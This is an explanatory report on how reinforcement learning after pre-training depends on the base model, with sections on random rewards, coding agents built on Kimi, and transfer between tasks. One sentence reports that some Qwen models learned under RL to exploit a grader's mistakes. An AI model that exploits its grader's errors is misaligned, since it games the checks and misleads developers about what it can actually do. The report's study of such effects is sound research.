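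Rewarding correct steps as well as the final answer raised pass@1 on the hardest problems by another 4–5%. In this task, a program can check each step against a known solution, but that is much harder in most real work, where the correct steps may not be known in advance.

### Training with one algorithm throughout

All of these experiments keep text prediction and RL in separate stages. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, show that the mathematics doesn't require this. Their main example is a form of RL called MaxRL. Let *p* be the model's chance of answering a prompt correctly, which is the sum of the probabilities *π*(*y*) of all the correct answers *y*. MaxRL tries to raise log *p*, and the direction in which it changes the weights is

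∇ log *p* = Σ<sub>correct *y*</sub> [*π*(*y*)/*p*] ∇ log *π*(*y*).

The fraction *π*(*y*)/*p* is the share of the model's correct answers that are *y*. The update is therefore the same as if the model were trained to predict text consisting of its own correct answers in those proportions.

In the earlier example of ten attempts with two successes, MaxRL gives each success a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, and ignores the failures. REINFORCE, a simpler form of RL that maximises the average reward, also fits the model to its correct answers, but gives more weight to prompts the model already answers well.

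Text prediction and RL differ partly in where the text comes from. In RL, the model learns from its own output after a grader has removed the failures, and this output changes as the model improves. The two methods can use the same update rule and still push the model towards very different behaviour.

Song and colleagues compared training a 124-million-parameter model in separate stages with mixing those stages. In the conventional version, they pre-trained the model on 20 billion tokens of text, then trained it on 510 million tokens of worked logic puzzles, and then used RL on new combinations of the operations in those puzzles. In the mixed version, which they call unified training, they included the worked puzzles in the last part of pre-training and again alongside RL.

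The best mixed schedules ended with higher accuracy than the best staged ones, including on puzzles larger than any in training. They also preserved general abilities better before RL began. But at intermediate computing budgets, staged training gave higher accuracy on puzzles of the sizes used in RL. The researchers tried more mixed schedules than staged ones, which gives mixing some advantage in a comparison of the best of each.

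Before RL, one staged model was more accurate on the main puzzles than any mixed model, but the best mixed models overtook it after RL. Here too, a developer who chose between the starting models by testing them before RL would have chosen the wrong one.

Results were more mixed with a 760-million-parameter model and ordinary training data. Adding up to 5% mid-training text during RL on maths slightly lowered maths accuracy, though the largest shares of that text gave the best coverage. It also lowered coding accuracy, but the models learned more from later RL on code and overtook the staged model. A stronger KL penalty didn't reproduce these benefits, which is similar to what OpenAI had found with InstructGPT.

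Training therefore doesn't have to happen in separate stages, and for small models separate stages aren't always best. Song and colleagues haven't found a mixture that works best in every case, and they expect that adapting a finished model to a new task will still require a separate stage.

### How much small models can tell us

The main lesson about coverage should apply to models of any size, because when every attempt at a problem fails and the reward is all or nothing, a large network gets no more information from that problem than a small one. But coverage that is too low for one training run may be enough for a run with more attempts. At Gemma's success rate of roughly 1 in 21,000, the 5.3 million attempts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero would include about 250 successes.

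The 300 worked combinations, the 1% of pre-training data and the 10.8% advantage all depend on the task and the model, so these numbers are unlikely to carry over to other experiments. Gemma and the two Qwen models responded differently to the same training, even though all three had fewer than 2 billion parameters. The models in *Echo Chamber* tended toward different formats at 150 million and 1 billion parameters.

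Larger models also start with much more varied knowledge. Olmo 3's pre-training set is almost 600 times the size of Zhang and colleagues' set, and it includes a lot of code, in which nested operations are common. A model like this is more likely to be able to combine two simple steps. It may still not know how to combine its skills for a long software task that few people have written down from start to finish. But when it fails at such a task, researchers can't easily tell whether it lacks the right combination or one of the skills.

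These experiments show that earlier training can change what the same RL achieves. In the most extreme case, copies of Qwen3-1.7B scored anywhere from 0% to 98.8% after identical RL. But Qu created those differences deliberately, by leaving an operation or its combinations out of the earlier training entirely. Commercial base models have probably all been trained on many examples of most common skills, so they are more likely to differ in how reliably they use those skills.

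## One training recipe on different base models, and different recipes on one

If base models were nearly interchangeable, the same RL should improve them by similar amounts. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two base models with about 3 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2, on Countdown, the number puzzle from earlier sections. For the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The puzzle takes a lot of searching and little mathematical knowledge.

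Qwen and Llama started with similar, low scores and went through the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, with four attempts at each puzzle. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

### Four habits

Gandhi and colleagues suspected that the difference came from how the models worked through a problem. They had another language model look for four habits in the written reasoning: verification (checking a result), backtracking (giving up on an approach that isn't working), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before any RL, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama 3.2, and also more often than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which still rarely backtracked.

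To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers briefly trained Llama before RL on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display particular habits. When the solutions included backtracking, Llama then improved through RL at least as much as Qwen had. In two control versions, the solutions contained either no reasoning or meaningless filler of the same length as the real reasoning. Llama stayed at about 30–35% with both, so longer answers alone didn't help.

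Llama did equally well when all the example solutions were wrong, as long as they showed the habits. The examples didn't need to be correct because the RL grader identifies correct answers, so the model mainly needs to produce attempts that sometimes succeed. If each guess at a puzzle has a 10% chance of being right, a model that checks its guess and tries again, up to five guesses in all, succeeds 41% of the time. This gives RL about four times as many successes to reinforce as it would get from a model that stops after one guess.

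After Llama had learned all four habits, RL increased its use of verification and backtracking and reduced its use of the other two. Gandhi and colleagues expect other kinds of tasks, such as coding, to favour different habits.

The example solutions were all for Countdown, so they may have taught Llama something about the game itself. The researchers therefore tried mid-training on general mathematical text. They sorted web documents by whether the text contained the habits, then had a larger Qwen model rewrite both groups as questions with reasoning and answers, producing two sets of 8.3 million tokens each. After training on the set with the habits, Llama reached about Qwen's level through RL, while the other set helped little. The same Qwen model rewrote both sets, so a general resemblance to Qwen's writing can't explain the difference.

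The two base models therefore responded differently to this RL recipe, but training Llama on a small data set removed the difference. Olmo 3's pre-training set is about 700,000 times the size of that set. The habits were rare even in the mathematical web text that Gandhi and colleagues sampled, so Qwen may have learned them from worked solutions later in its training instead of from ordinary web pages. If so, two developers could start with much the same web text and still end up with base models that respond very differently to RL. The evidence comes from two small models and one puzzle, however, and doesn't show how large such differences are between commercial models.

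### When random rewards raise scores

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in maths, with rewards assigned at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders in RLVR, reports that the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. It also reports that Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and that Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition newer than the model.

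Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right. A correct attempt is as likely as a wrong one to score above its group's average, so the training updates should cancel out over time. Researchers have proposed three explanations for why Qwen improved anyway.

One possible explanation for why random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math is a side effect of clipping. Many RL algorithms limit how far an update can move a token's probability, typically to 20% of its current value in either direction. A token that starts at 2% can rise to 2.4% or fall to 1.6% before the algorithm stops moving it further. A token that starts at 90% can't reach its upper limit of 108%, so only the lower limit of 72% can stop it. Over many random updates, tokens that were already likely gain a little probability. Qwen2.5-Math already tended to reason in a style resembling code, and strengthening that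 tendency may have made it more accurate. The small models in *Echo Chamber* also improved most while switching to a single format, though their rewards were correct.

Another explanation is contamination, meaning that Qwen had seen the test problems in training. When researchers gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Alibaba acknowledges in its technical report that contamination is possible because the training and validation sets of MATH are closely similar. If a model has partly memorised the answers, training may raise its score just by making it recall them more often.

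The third explanation is that stronger models benefit more. Its supporters argue that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and report gains from random rewards on models outside the Qwen family too. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

A formatting problem like the one Ettinger and colleagues found with Olmo 3 can make one model family's score before RL unfairly low, which exaggerates its improvement from RL.

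*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to find out how much a model can improve without being told which answers are right. In one experiment, two versions of OLMo 2 learned from the same attempts and random rewards, and one changed more than the other. In another, the training prompts were strings of random tokens, either alone or with an instruction to solve a maths problem. After 500 steps, accuracy differed sharply between models trained with the instruction and those trained without it. Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern, so the response to random rewards isn't confined to one model family. It depends on the starting model and on what the prompt leads that model to write.

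Base models also differ in how readily RL leads them to exploit a grader's mistakes. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 didn't learn to exploit them even after training that primed it to do so, while Qwen models of similar size did.

These results are a reason for some caution about the experiments in earlier sections, many of which used Qwen models. One model family's gain on an old maths test may come from memorised problems or a style of reasoning that other families lack. The gain is more convincing if it also appears in another family and on problems written after the models were trained.

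### A better score before RL, a worse one after

The training between pre-training and RL can also make the same base model a better or worse starting point for RL. At many companies, one team handles supervised training and another handles RL, and the first team gives the second the model with the best test scores. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is a good way to choose a model. They trained hundreds of models, with up to 12 billion parameters each, first on worked solutions and then with RL, using more than a million GPU hours.

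Among models that started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the score before RL explained only 43% of the variation in scores after RL. Repeating the same examples could make the earlier score misleadingly high. Eight passes through the examples gave better results than two before RL, but clearly worse results afterwards. Training only on short solutions could do the same. With a 12-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, the shortest examples raised scores faster than a random selection but led to a significantly lower score after RL. Short solutions are closer to what the model already writes, so it learns them easily but gains less that RL can build on.

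The same recipe also affected model families differently. As Kang and colleagues added more worked solutions, Mistral's scores improved both before and after RL. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model's pre-RL score also improved substantially, but its final score stayed the same. When the researchers repeated the examples instead, Qwen's final score fell, even though its pre-RL score was far above the base model's. One base model can therefore look better than another simply because the recipe suits it. Gandhi and colleagues' comparison has this limitation too, since the recipe that favoured Qwen worked well for Llama after a small change.

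Kang and colleagues found two better predictors. One was pass@k with a large *k*, which fits the idea that RL turns occasional successes into reliable ones. The other was the loss on worked solutions that the model hadn't trained on. When this loss rose sharply during supervised training, the model had less to gain from RL. These measures explained up to 50 percentage points more of the variation.

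### Coding models that start from Kimi

A fairer test of what post-training contributes would have several developers start from the same base model. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and two American companies, Cursor and Cognition, have used them to make coding agents, which work on software through many steps of reading, editing and testing. Cursor makes the Composer models, and Cognition makes the SWE models.

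| Model | Starting model | Training the developer added |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | Mid-training on code, brief instruction tuning, RL |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Further text prediction on code, RL with more synthetic tasks |
| SWE-1.7 | Kimi K2.7 | RL |
| SWE-2 | Kimi K3 | RL |
| SWE-2.1 | Kimi K3 | RL |

Cursor evidently thought the choice of base model mattered. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company chose Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, by testing how well candidate models predicted Cursor's own code, what they knew about programming and how well they kept track of changing information. Cursor also considered the cost and speed of running them.

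Cursor then tested whether mid-training would improve the results of RL. It gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of mid-training, followed by the same brief supervised training and the same RL. In this small test, a lower loss on Cursor's code before RL predicted a higher reward afterwards, although in theory a model's loss can fall without making it readier for RL.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot confirmed that Composer 2 started from K2.5. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes a Cursor executive as saying that only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from the base model. Cursor says its own additional training and RL accounted for 85% of the computation behind Composer 2.5. If both figures count Moonshot's training in the same way, Cursor's training used about three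 times as much computation as Moonshot's for Composer 2, and between five and six times as much for Composer 2.5.

These shares are very large compared with the under 2% that RLHF took for InstructGPT. But they include text prediction on code as well as RL, so they don't show how much computation went into post-training alone. Cognition says it tripled the number of RL environments for SWE-2 and trained SWE-2.1 for much longer, but neither fact shows what share of computation the training used.

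Composer 2 and 2.5 start from the same weights. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software problems in several programming languages, Cursor reports 73.7% for Composer 2. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports Cursor's figure of 79.8% for Composer 2.5. Cursor trained the newer model with 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2 and a new kind of feedback. Where an attempt went wrong, Cursor inserted a short written hint, recorded how the hint changed the model's probabilities, and trained the model towards those probabilities. Cursor also used more computation, so the six-point gain can't be credited to any one change. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* also lists the additional training data as undisclosed.

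Cursor reports that RL on Composer 2 raised both its average score and its best result over several attempts. This suggests that RL increased coverage, contrary to what Yue and colleagues found in smaller models. Part of the difference could be because Yue and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same problems, while Cursor never repeated a prompt.

### Comparing Composer with SWE

Cognition has published scores for its own model, the Kimi model it started from and Composer 2.5 together. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, give these percentages:

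| Test | Kimi K2.7 Code | SWE-1.7 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 30.1 | 42.3 | 25.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.7 | 81.5 | 76.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.5 | 77.8 | 71.6 |

SWE-1.7 scores 4 to 12 points higher than its starting model, Kimi K2.7, on all three tests. Moonshot had already trained Kimi K2.7 extensively with RL, so Pan and colleagues take the gains as evidence against a ceiling on what post-training can do. The largest gain is on FrontierCode, Cognition's own benchmark, which reflects the same principles of good software engineering that the company used to guide SWE-1.7's training.

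The comparison with Composer 2.5 is much weaker, because Composer started from the older K2.5. Its lower scores could reflect Cursor's recipe, the older starting model or both. Scores also depend on how each company runs the tests. Cognition measured Composer 2.5 at 71.6% on SWE-bench Multilingual, while Cursor reports 79.8%, which would put it ahead of SWE-1.7. The gap may arise because Cursor trains Composer with its own product's tools, and the model may do worse with others.

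Post-training also changed what the model was willing to do. In a post on X, Cognition (2026) said that Kimi K2.7 completed 87% of a set of tasks that other models refuse over human-rights concerns. Cognition says it trained SWE-1.7 to behave like American models on such requests. This is the company's own claim, but it describes a difference that coding scores wouldn't reveal.

### Two recipes on Kimi K3

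For its next model, SWE-2, Cognition switched to Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that Cognition's RL raised K3's score on FrontierCode 1.1 from 44.2% to 50.0%, and its scores on three other coding tests by 4.5 to 6 points. Much of the improvement over SWE-1.7 comes from the new starting model. K3 as Moonshot released it already scored higher than SWE-1.7 on FrontierCode, and Cognition's training added about half as many points to K3 as it had to K2.7. But some of K3's advantage comes from Moonshot's RL rather than pre-training.

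Moonshot and Cognition trained K3 quite differently. Moonshot trained a separate expert model for each combination of subject and effort level, then distilled them into one. Cognition used a single RL run for all effort levels, with a reward for success minus a cost penalty that varied by effort level.

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), published that November, describes a second model trained "with pure reinforcement learning on Kimi K3". It offers the closest thing to a test of two RL recipes on one large starting model. The table gives Cognition's published scores, as percentages, with those of Moonshot's own newer model, Kimi K3.1:

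| Test | SWE-2 | SWE-2.1 | Kimi K3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 24.2 | 50.0 | 59.7 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 24.1 | 41.3 | 19.9 |
| ProgramBench | 17.0 | 44.0 | 31.5 |
| SWE-Atlas QA | 63.7 | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| ExploitBench (security flaws) | 36.1 | 80.0 | 74.7 |

SWE-2.1 gained 44 points over SWE-2 on ExploitBench but only 7 on SWE-Atlas QA, where SWE-2 already did fairly well. Training after pre-training can therefore greatly change a model's relative strengths as well as its overall capability. Cognition had expanded the training tasks to areas such as science and cybersecurity, changed the algorithm to keep the length of attempts stable, and trained for longer. Its report doesn't separate the effects of these changes, so the better results don't necessarily show that the new recipe is better for a given amount of computation.

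SWE-2.1's gain over K3 is harder to establish because the newer results are for K3.1, not K3. In September, SWE-2 beat K3 on all four coding tests, so K3 would probably also score below SWE-2 on the newer versions. If so, SWE-2.1 improved on K3 by at least 17 points on FrontierCode 2.0 and 26 on Terminal-Bench 4.1.

K3.1 could provide the missing comparison between two companies if Moonshot made it from the same pre-trained weights as K3. The name suggests this, but Cognition's post doesn't establish it. K3.1 scores about 10 points higher than SWE-2.1 on Terminal-Bench and about 21 points lower on FrontierCode. If the weights are shared, that would be a good example of two developers taking one base model in different directions, but if Moonshot also did more pre-training, some of the difference would come from that.

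## Does training on one kind of task carry over to others?

If RL on any one task improved every ability equally, a developer's choice of tasks would hardly show in its model's capability profile. If RL improves only the practised task and its close relatives, every choice leaves a mark, and a deeper one if practising one task makes the model worse at others. (The research group Epoch AI has come at this from the other end, by asking whether general capability is one ability or many.)

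Whether training carries over depends a lot on how different the new task is. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that has practised shopping on Amazon and might next face eBay or a maths problem. They say that much of the reported evidence for transfer from RL involves similar tasks, like the move from Amazon to eBay.

### A card game with changed rules

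Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested this nearer kind of transfer by changing the rules between training and testing. They used an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that can read images. In their card game, the model must combine the values of four cards, using each once, to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt includes the new rule. With a king, an 8, a 3 and a 2, for example, 10 + 8 + 3 × 2 works in training but not in the test, where one solution is (13 + 3) × 2 − 8.

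The other task is navigating city streets from written instructions. The model moves by compass directions such as "northeast" in training and by relative directions such as "slightly left" in the test.

The model first had some supervised training on each task. The researchers then gave one copy more supervised training and another copy RL, with equal computation. These are the results under the changed rules, as percentages of games solved or of navigation steps taken correctly:

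| Task | Before | After more supervised training | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% probably means that the model kept answering with compass directions when the new rules didn't allow them, since it is unlikely to have lost its whole sense of direction. RL avoided this drop, but its gains in the card game were small, and the RL model still failed 85% of the text games. The gains also depended on letting the model revise its answer after comments from a checking program. Under the new rules, RL added about half a percentage point with one try per game and six points with ten tries.

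RL helped much more when only the appearance of the task changed. RL training on black suits raised the model's score on red suits from 23.6% to 41.2%, while further supervised training lowered it to 13.7%. RL training on routes in New York raised the model's success rate in cities around the world from 16.7% to 77.8%.

RL failed when the model had no supervised training first, because its answers were so long and unstructured that the checker couldn't reward any of them. It also failed on a copy with too much supervised training, which kept applying the old rule even after RL.

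However, supervised training doesn't always generalise this badly. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes the gap partly to training data and proposes narrowing it by filtering the supervised examples. It also notes that distillation can beat RL at teaching small models to reason.

### From maths to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, looked at transfer over a greater distance. They tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models on maths, on other reasoning such as coding and science, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. To compare the models, they defined a transferability index:

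TI = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tests) / (average relative gain on maths tests).

If a model's maths scores are on average 50% higher than its base model's and its other scores are 10% higher, the index is 20. A negative index means the model got better at maths and worse elsewhere. Models trained with RL consistently had higher indices than models trained on worked solutions, which often got worse at the tasks that need little reasoning.

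Those models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also trained three copies of one base model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3, on maths alone. One copy went through RL with a reward for correct answers. The other two imitated correct solutions from a larger Qwen model, either with its long written reasoning or without it. The scores are percentages:

| Test | Base model | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, no long reasoning | RL |
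|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| Spotting false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

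RL on maths raised the coding score by 11 points and the science score by 15. It barely affected the instruction-following score, but that score fell by about 27 points for both copies trained by imitation.

The index is unreliable. The copy that imitated solutions without long reasoning has by far the highest index for other reasoning, at 741, against 80 for the RL copy. This is partly because the index divides by the maths gain, which was small for this copy. The planning test also dominates the average. Without it, the published scores would give an index of about −25 for this copy and about 15 for the RL copy.

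All three copies gained more than 50 points on planning after training only on maths. This seems more likely to be because the base model often answered in a form the grader couldn't read than because maths taught all three to plan. The imitating copies' scores of 2–3% on false statements may have a similar cause. Coding is better evidence of transfer, because only the RL copy improved at it.

Huan and colleagues trace the difference to how much each method changed the model. When they asked for a resignation email, the base model ranked only 14 tokens in the RL-trained copy's reply differently from how that copy ranked them, compared with 158 for a copy trained by imitation. Many of those 158 were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which suit a long maths solution but not a resignation email. RL reinforces text that the model already writes, so it is less likely to change unrelated habits.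 Bansal and colleagues saw the same contrast in a much smaller model, where RL on maths left general abilities almost unchanged.

Transfer is also uneven among reasoning tasks. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of RL environments, reports that training on maths, code or science helps with the other two because pre-training covers all three heavily, while abstract logic benefits very little. It also warns that training only on very hard problems, such as those from AIME, can sharply lower accuracy on simpler related tasks, including short programming exercises.

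### Agents that improve at one task and get worse at others

Liu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, studied agents in four simulated environments described in text. In WebShop, the agent looks for a product that fits a customer's request. In Sokoban, it pushes a box across a grid without getting it stuck. In ALFWorld, it does household chores with commands such as "open fridge". In SciWorld, it carries out laboratory experiments, handling objects much as it does in ALFWorld. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with RL on one environment at a time and tested it on the others, repeating each experiment three times.

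The model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld at first, so there was little ability to lose. The researchers therefore prepared two starting versions. One had 20 steps of RL on WebShop. The other had a supervised warm-up on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. These are the warmed-up version's success rates, as percentages:

| RL training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
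|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

The model improved greatly at whatever it practised and got worse at most other tasks. Across both starting versions of the model, success fell in 16 of 18 tests on environments it hadn't trained on and rose by at most 1.5 points in the other two.

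Although SciWorld is the environment most similar to ALFWorld, training on ALFWorld lowered the SciWorld score more than training on shopping or box-pushing did. Liu and colleagues suggest that training in an environment does less damage to performance elsewhere if the agent has more text to read at each step and must plan further ahead. ALFWorld's descriptions are about half as long as those in Sokoban, the box-pushing game.

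Four environments are too few to establish this by correlation, so the researchers changed one of the two properties directly. In about half the training attempts, they added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall or a monitor showing a shopping page. For the warmed-up version, this raised the total score on the other environments by 6% to 33%, depending on the training environment. But the added details mostly limited the drop in scores, and only one of the nine scores ended up higher than before RL.

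Models that reasoned step by step in writing during RL also kept more of their ability in other environments than models that acted without reasoning, although they weren't always better at the task they were trained on.

Training on maths improved Huan and colleagues' model at coding, but training in any one of these four environments didn't clearly improve performance in another. One plausible reason is that careful written reasoning helps with both maths and code, whereas commands for opening a fridge don't help in an online shop. The models also differ, and Gandhi and colleagues found that Qwen and Llama respond very differently to RL even on the same puzzle, so the contrast can't be attributed to the tasks alone.

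### The two students and the case for breadth

In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, but even more so, because developers gather every competition problem ever written and then generate more.

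Liu and colleagues' results fit this picture of narrow skill and include something close to a test of extra practice. When they doubled the RL on Sokoban from 150 to 300 steps, the model's improvement at Sokoban rose from about 36 points to 68, but its ranking on the other environments fell only slightly. It still did better there than models trained on ALFWorld or WebShop that had gained no more on their own training tasks. So the choice of practice task mattered as well as the amount. Huan and colleagues' coding result fits the analogy less well, since practice in one subject did improve performance in another.

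Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, expects this narrowness to fade as training broadens. In the February 2026 interview *We are near the end of the exponential*, Patel asked him why companies build RL environments for skills such as using Slack if models can learn on the job. Amodei compared RL with the early history of pre-training. GPT-1 learned from a small, mostly literary set of texts and didn't generalise well to other kinds. GPT-2 learned from text from across the internet, and could continue a list of house sizes and prices by roughly working out the trend, though it had never seen that exact problem. He sees RL broadening in the same way, from maths contests to code and now to many other tasks. He said the aim is to get the model to generalise, not to teach it every skill.

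Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, takes a similar view. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked what technical obstacle might keep AI from transforming the world by 2036. Millidge answered that models might become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment but never generalise beyond it. He thought this unlikely because RL already generalises in practice.

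Neither gave measurements. A direct test would hold the total amount of RL fixed, spread it over one, ten or a hundred kinds of task, and then test the model on kinds it hadn't trained on. Liu and colleagues trained on one environment at a time, so their results don't show what a hundred would do. Their finding on irrelevant details does suggest that even superficial variety helps a little. Chu and colleagues also cite older evidence from supervised training, the FLAN work, which found that tuning on a wide range of tasks improved results on unfamiliar ones. Cognition's move to broader RL tasks for SWE-2.1 doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the company changed other parts of the training too.

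Training on many kinds of task could also produce a model that is useful for general work, even if practice on each kind helps only with similar ones. Suppose users want a thousand kinds of task done, and each training environment improves the one kind it practises and four similar kinds. A model trained in ten environments would then improve at no more than 50 kinds of task, while one trained in 200 could improve at all thousand. The second model would seem to users to generalise far better, though each environment still improves only five kinds. Amodei could then be right about what users will see, and Sutskever about how the models learn. This matters for comparing developers, because two companies that train on different sets of environments might produce similar models if both sets are broad, but not if both are narrow.

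### Tasks that a program can check

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, says code and maths improve more than writing or consulting because RL works efficiently only when a program can check the result, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), he wrote that models "spike" near checkable subjects and are uneven overall. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, which covers a talk he gave in April 2026, mentions models that are superb at code but give foolish advice about whether to walk 50 metres to a car wash.

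The explanation depends on transfer being limited. If practice in maths improved everything equally, it would hardly matter that no program can grade a consultant's report. The experiments support limited transfer, but they also suggest that a reliable check isn't enough. All four of Liu and colleagues' environments have reliable checks, yet practising in one environment still lowered success in the others. Developers can easily use RL only on tasks that a program can check, and they still have to choose among those tasks.

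Patel suggested to Amodei that stressing checkable tasks implies little faith in generalisation. Amodei replied that models already generalise substantially from tasks with checkable results to tasks without them, though he still had some doubt about work such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the CRISPR gene-editing method, or writing a novel. The experiments here can't settle this, because they all measured transfer with tests that a program can score. Improvement in writing and consulting is also hard to measure, which may explain part of the apparent lag in those areas.

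### When is a task new?

Researchers can call a task new only if they know what the model has already trained on, and few developers disclose all of it. Researchers usually know which tasks they added in their own RL but little about what the base model had seen. For example, Qwen could complete many MATH-500 problems from memory. ALFWorld had been public for about three years before Llama 3.1 came out, so Llama's pre-training text may well have included descriptions of it.

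Even without memorised answers, RL on one subject can bring out an ability the model already had in another. In an invented example, a base model reasons step by step on 20% of coding problems and solves 60% of those, but solves only 20% of the rest. Its overall score is 28%. If RL on maths teaches it to reason step by step every time, its coding score rises to 60%, although it has learned nothing about code. This is still transfer, and useful to a programmer, but the model has only carried over a habit of reasoning step by step, which wouldn't help with a programming language it had never seen.

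Failures are just as hard to interpret. Sutskever pointed out that a model may make a mistake simply because the pre-training data happened to offer less support for that task. If a model solves one problem and fails at a similar one, an observer might conclude that it generalises badly, when the pre-training data may just have covered the first problem better.

Earlier training can also affect how much a model forgets. One version of a model had learned WebShop through a short run of RL, while another had a warm-up that included WebShop. After RL on Sokoban, the first version's WebShop success fell from 34.4% to 15.0%, but the second's fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. The warm-up used the model's own WebShop attempts, including failures, so plain familiarity with the environment seems to have helped. The warm-up didn't include Sokoban, and the warmed-up version forgot more of that task. After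 RL on WebShop, its Sokoban score fell from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the other version's stayed at about 12.5%.

A commercial developer's mid-training could have the same effect. If two companies ran identical RL on code but only one had included office tasks in mid-training, that company's model would probably keep more of its skill at office work. Outsiders who couldn't see the mid-training might attribute the difference to a better RL recipe.

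New benchmarks don't solve the problem. Karpathy says he has lost trust in benchmarks because their results are, almost by definition, checkable, which makes it easy for developers to train on similar tasks. Sutskever thinks developers do this inadvertently. A model may therefore do well on a test published last month because it has practised similar tasks. Tasks with meaningless names, like Yuan and colleagues' string functions, carry much less of this risk, but they are very different from the work most people want done. With an open model such as Olmo 3, researchers can search the training data before they call a task new, but a search finds copies of a problem far more easily than different problems that require the same skill.

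## What developers choose to reward, and how much they train on it

Practice on one task improves a model at some tasks more than others, so a developer's choice of tasks should show in the finished model. Pre-training involves less of this choice, because web text covers thousands of subjects that nobody at the company had in mind, whereas an RL environment exists only because someone decided to build it. Sutskever told Patel that the answer to what data to use in pre-training was "everything". That overstates this a little, since some developers deliberately add text written by AI and others try to remove it, as Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes.

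### What RL makes developers decide

Developers have to choose which tasks to train their models on. Microsoft AI used RL to train three specialist models, one for science and maths, one for programming and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, then combined them into a single model. A company with different customers might have chosen other specialties. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it trained Astra to make slides, spreadsheets and documents that follow the conventions of fields such as law and accounting, though it doesn't say how much of that training was RL.

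Developers also decide which tools the model can use during training. An appendix to Microsoft AI's report describes the tools for its software agent. A model can come to rely on the tools it was trained with, which may be why Cursor's Composer 2.5 scored lower when Cognition tested it.

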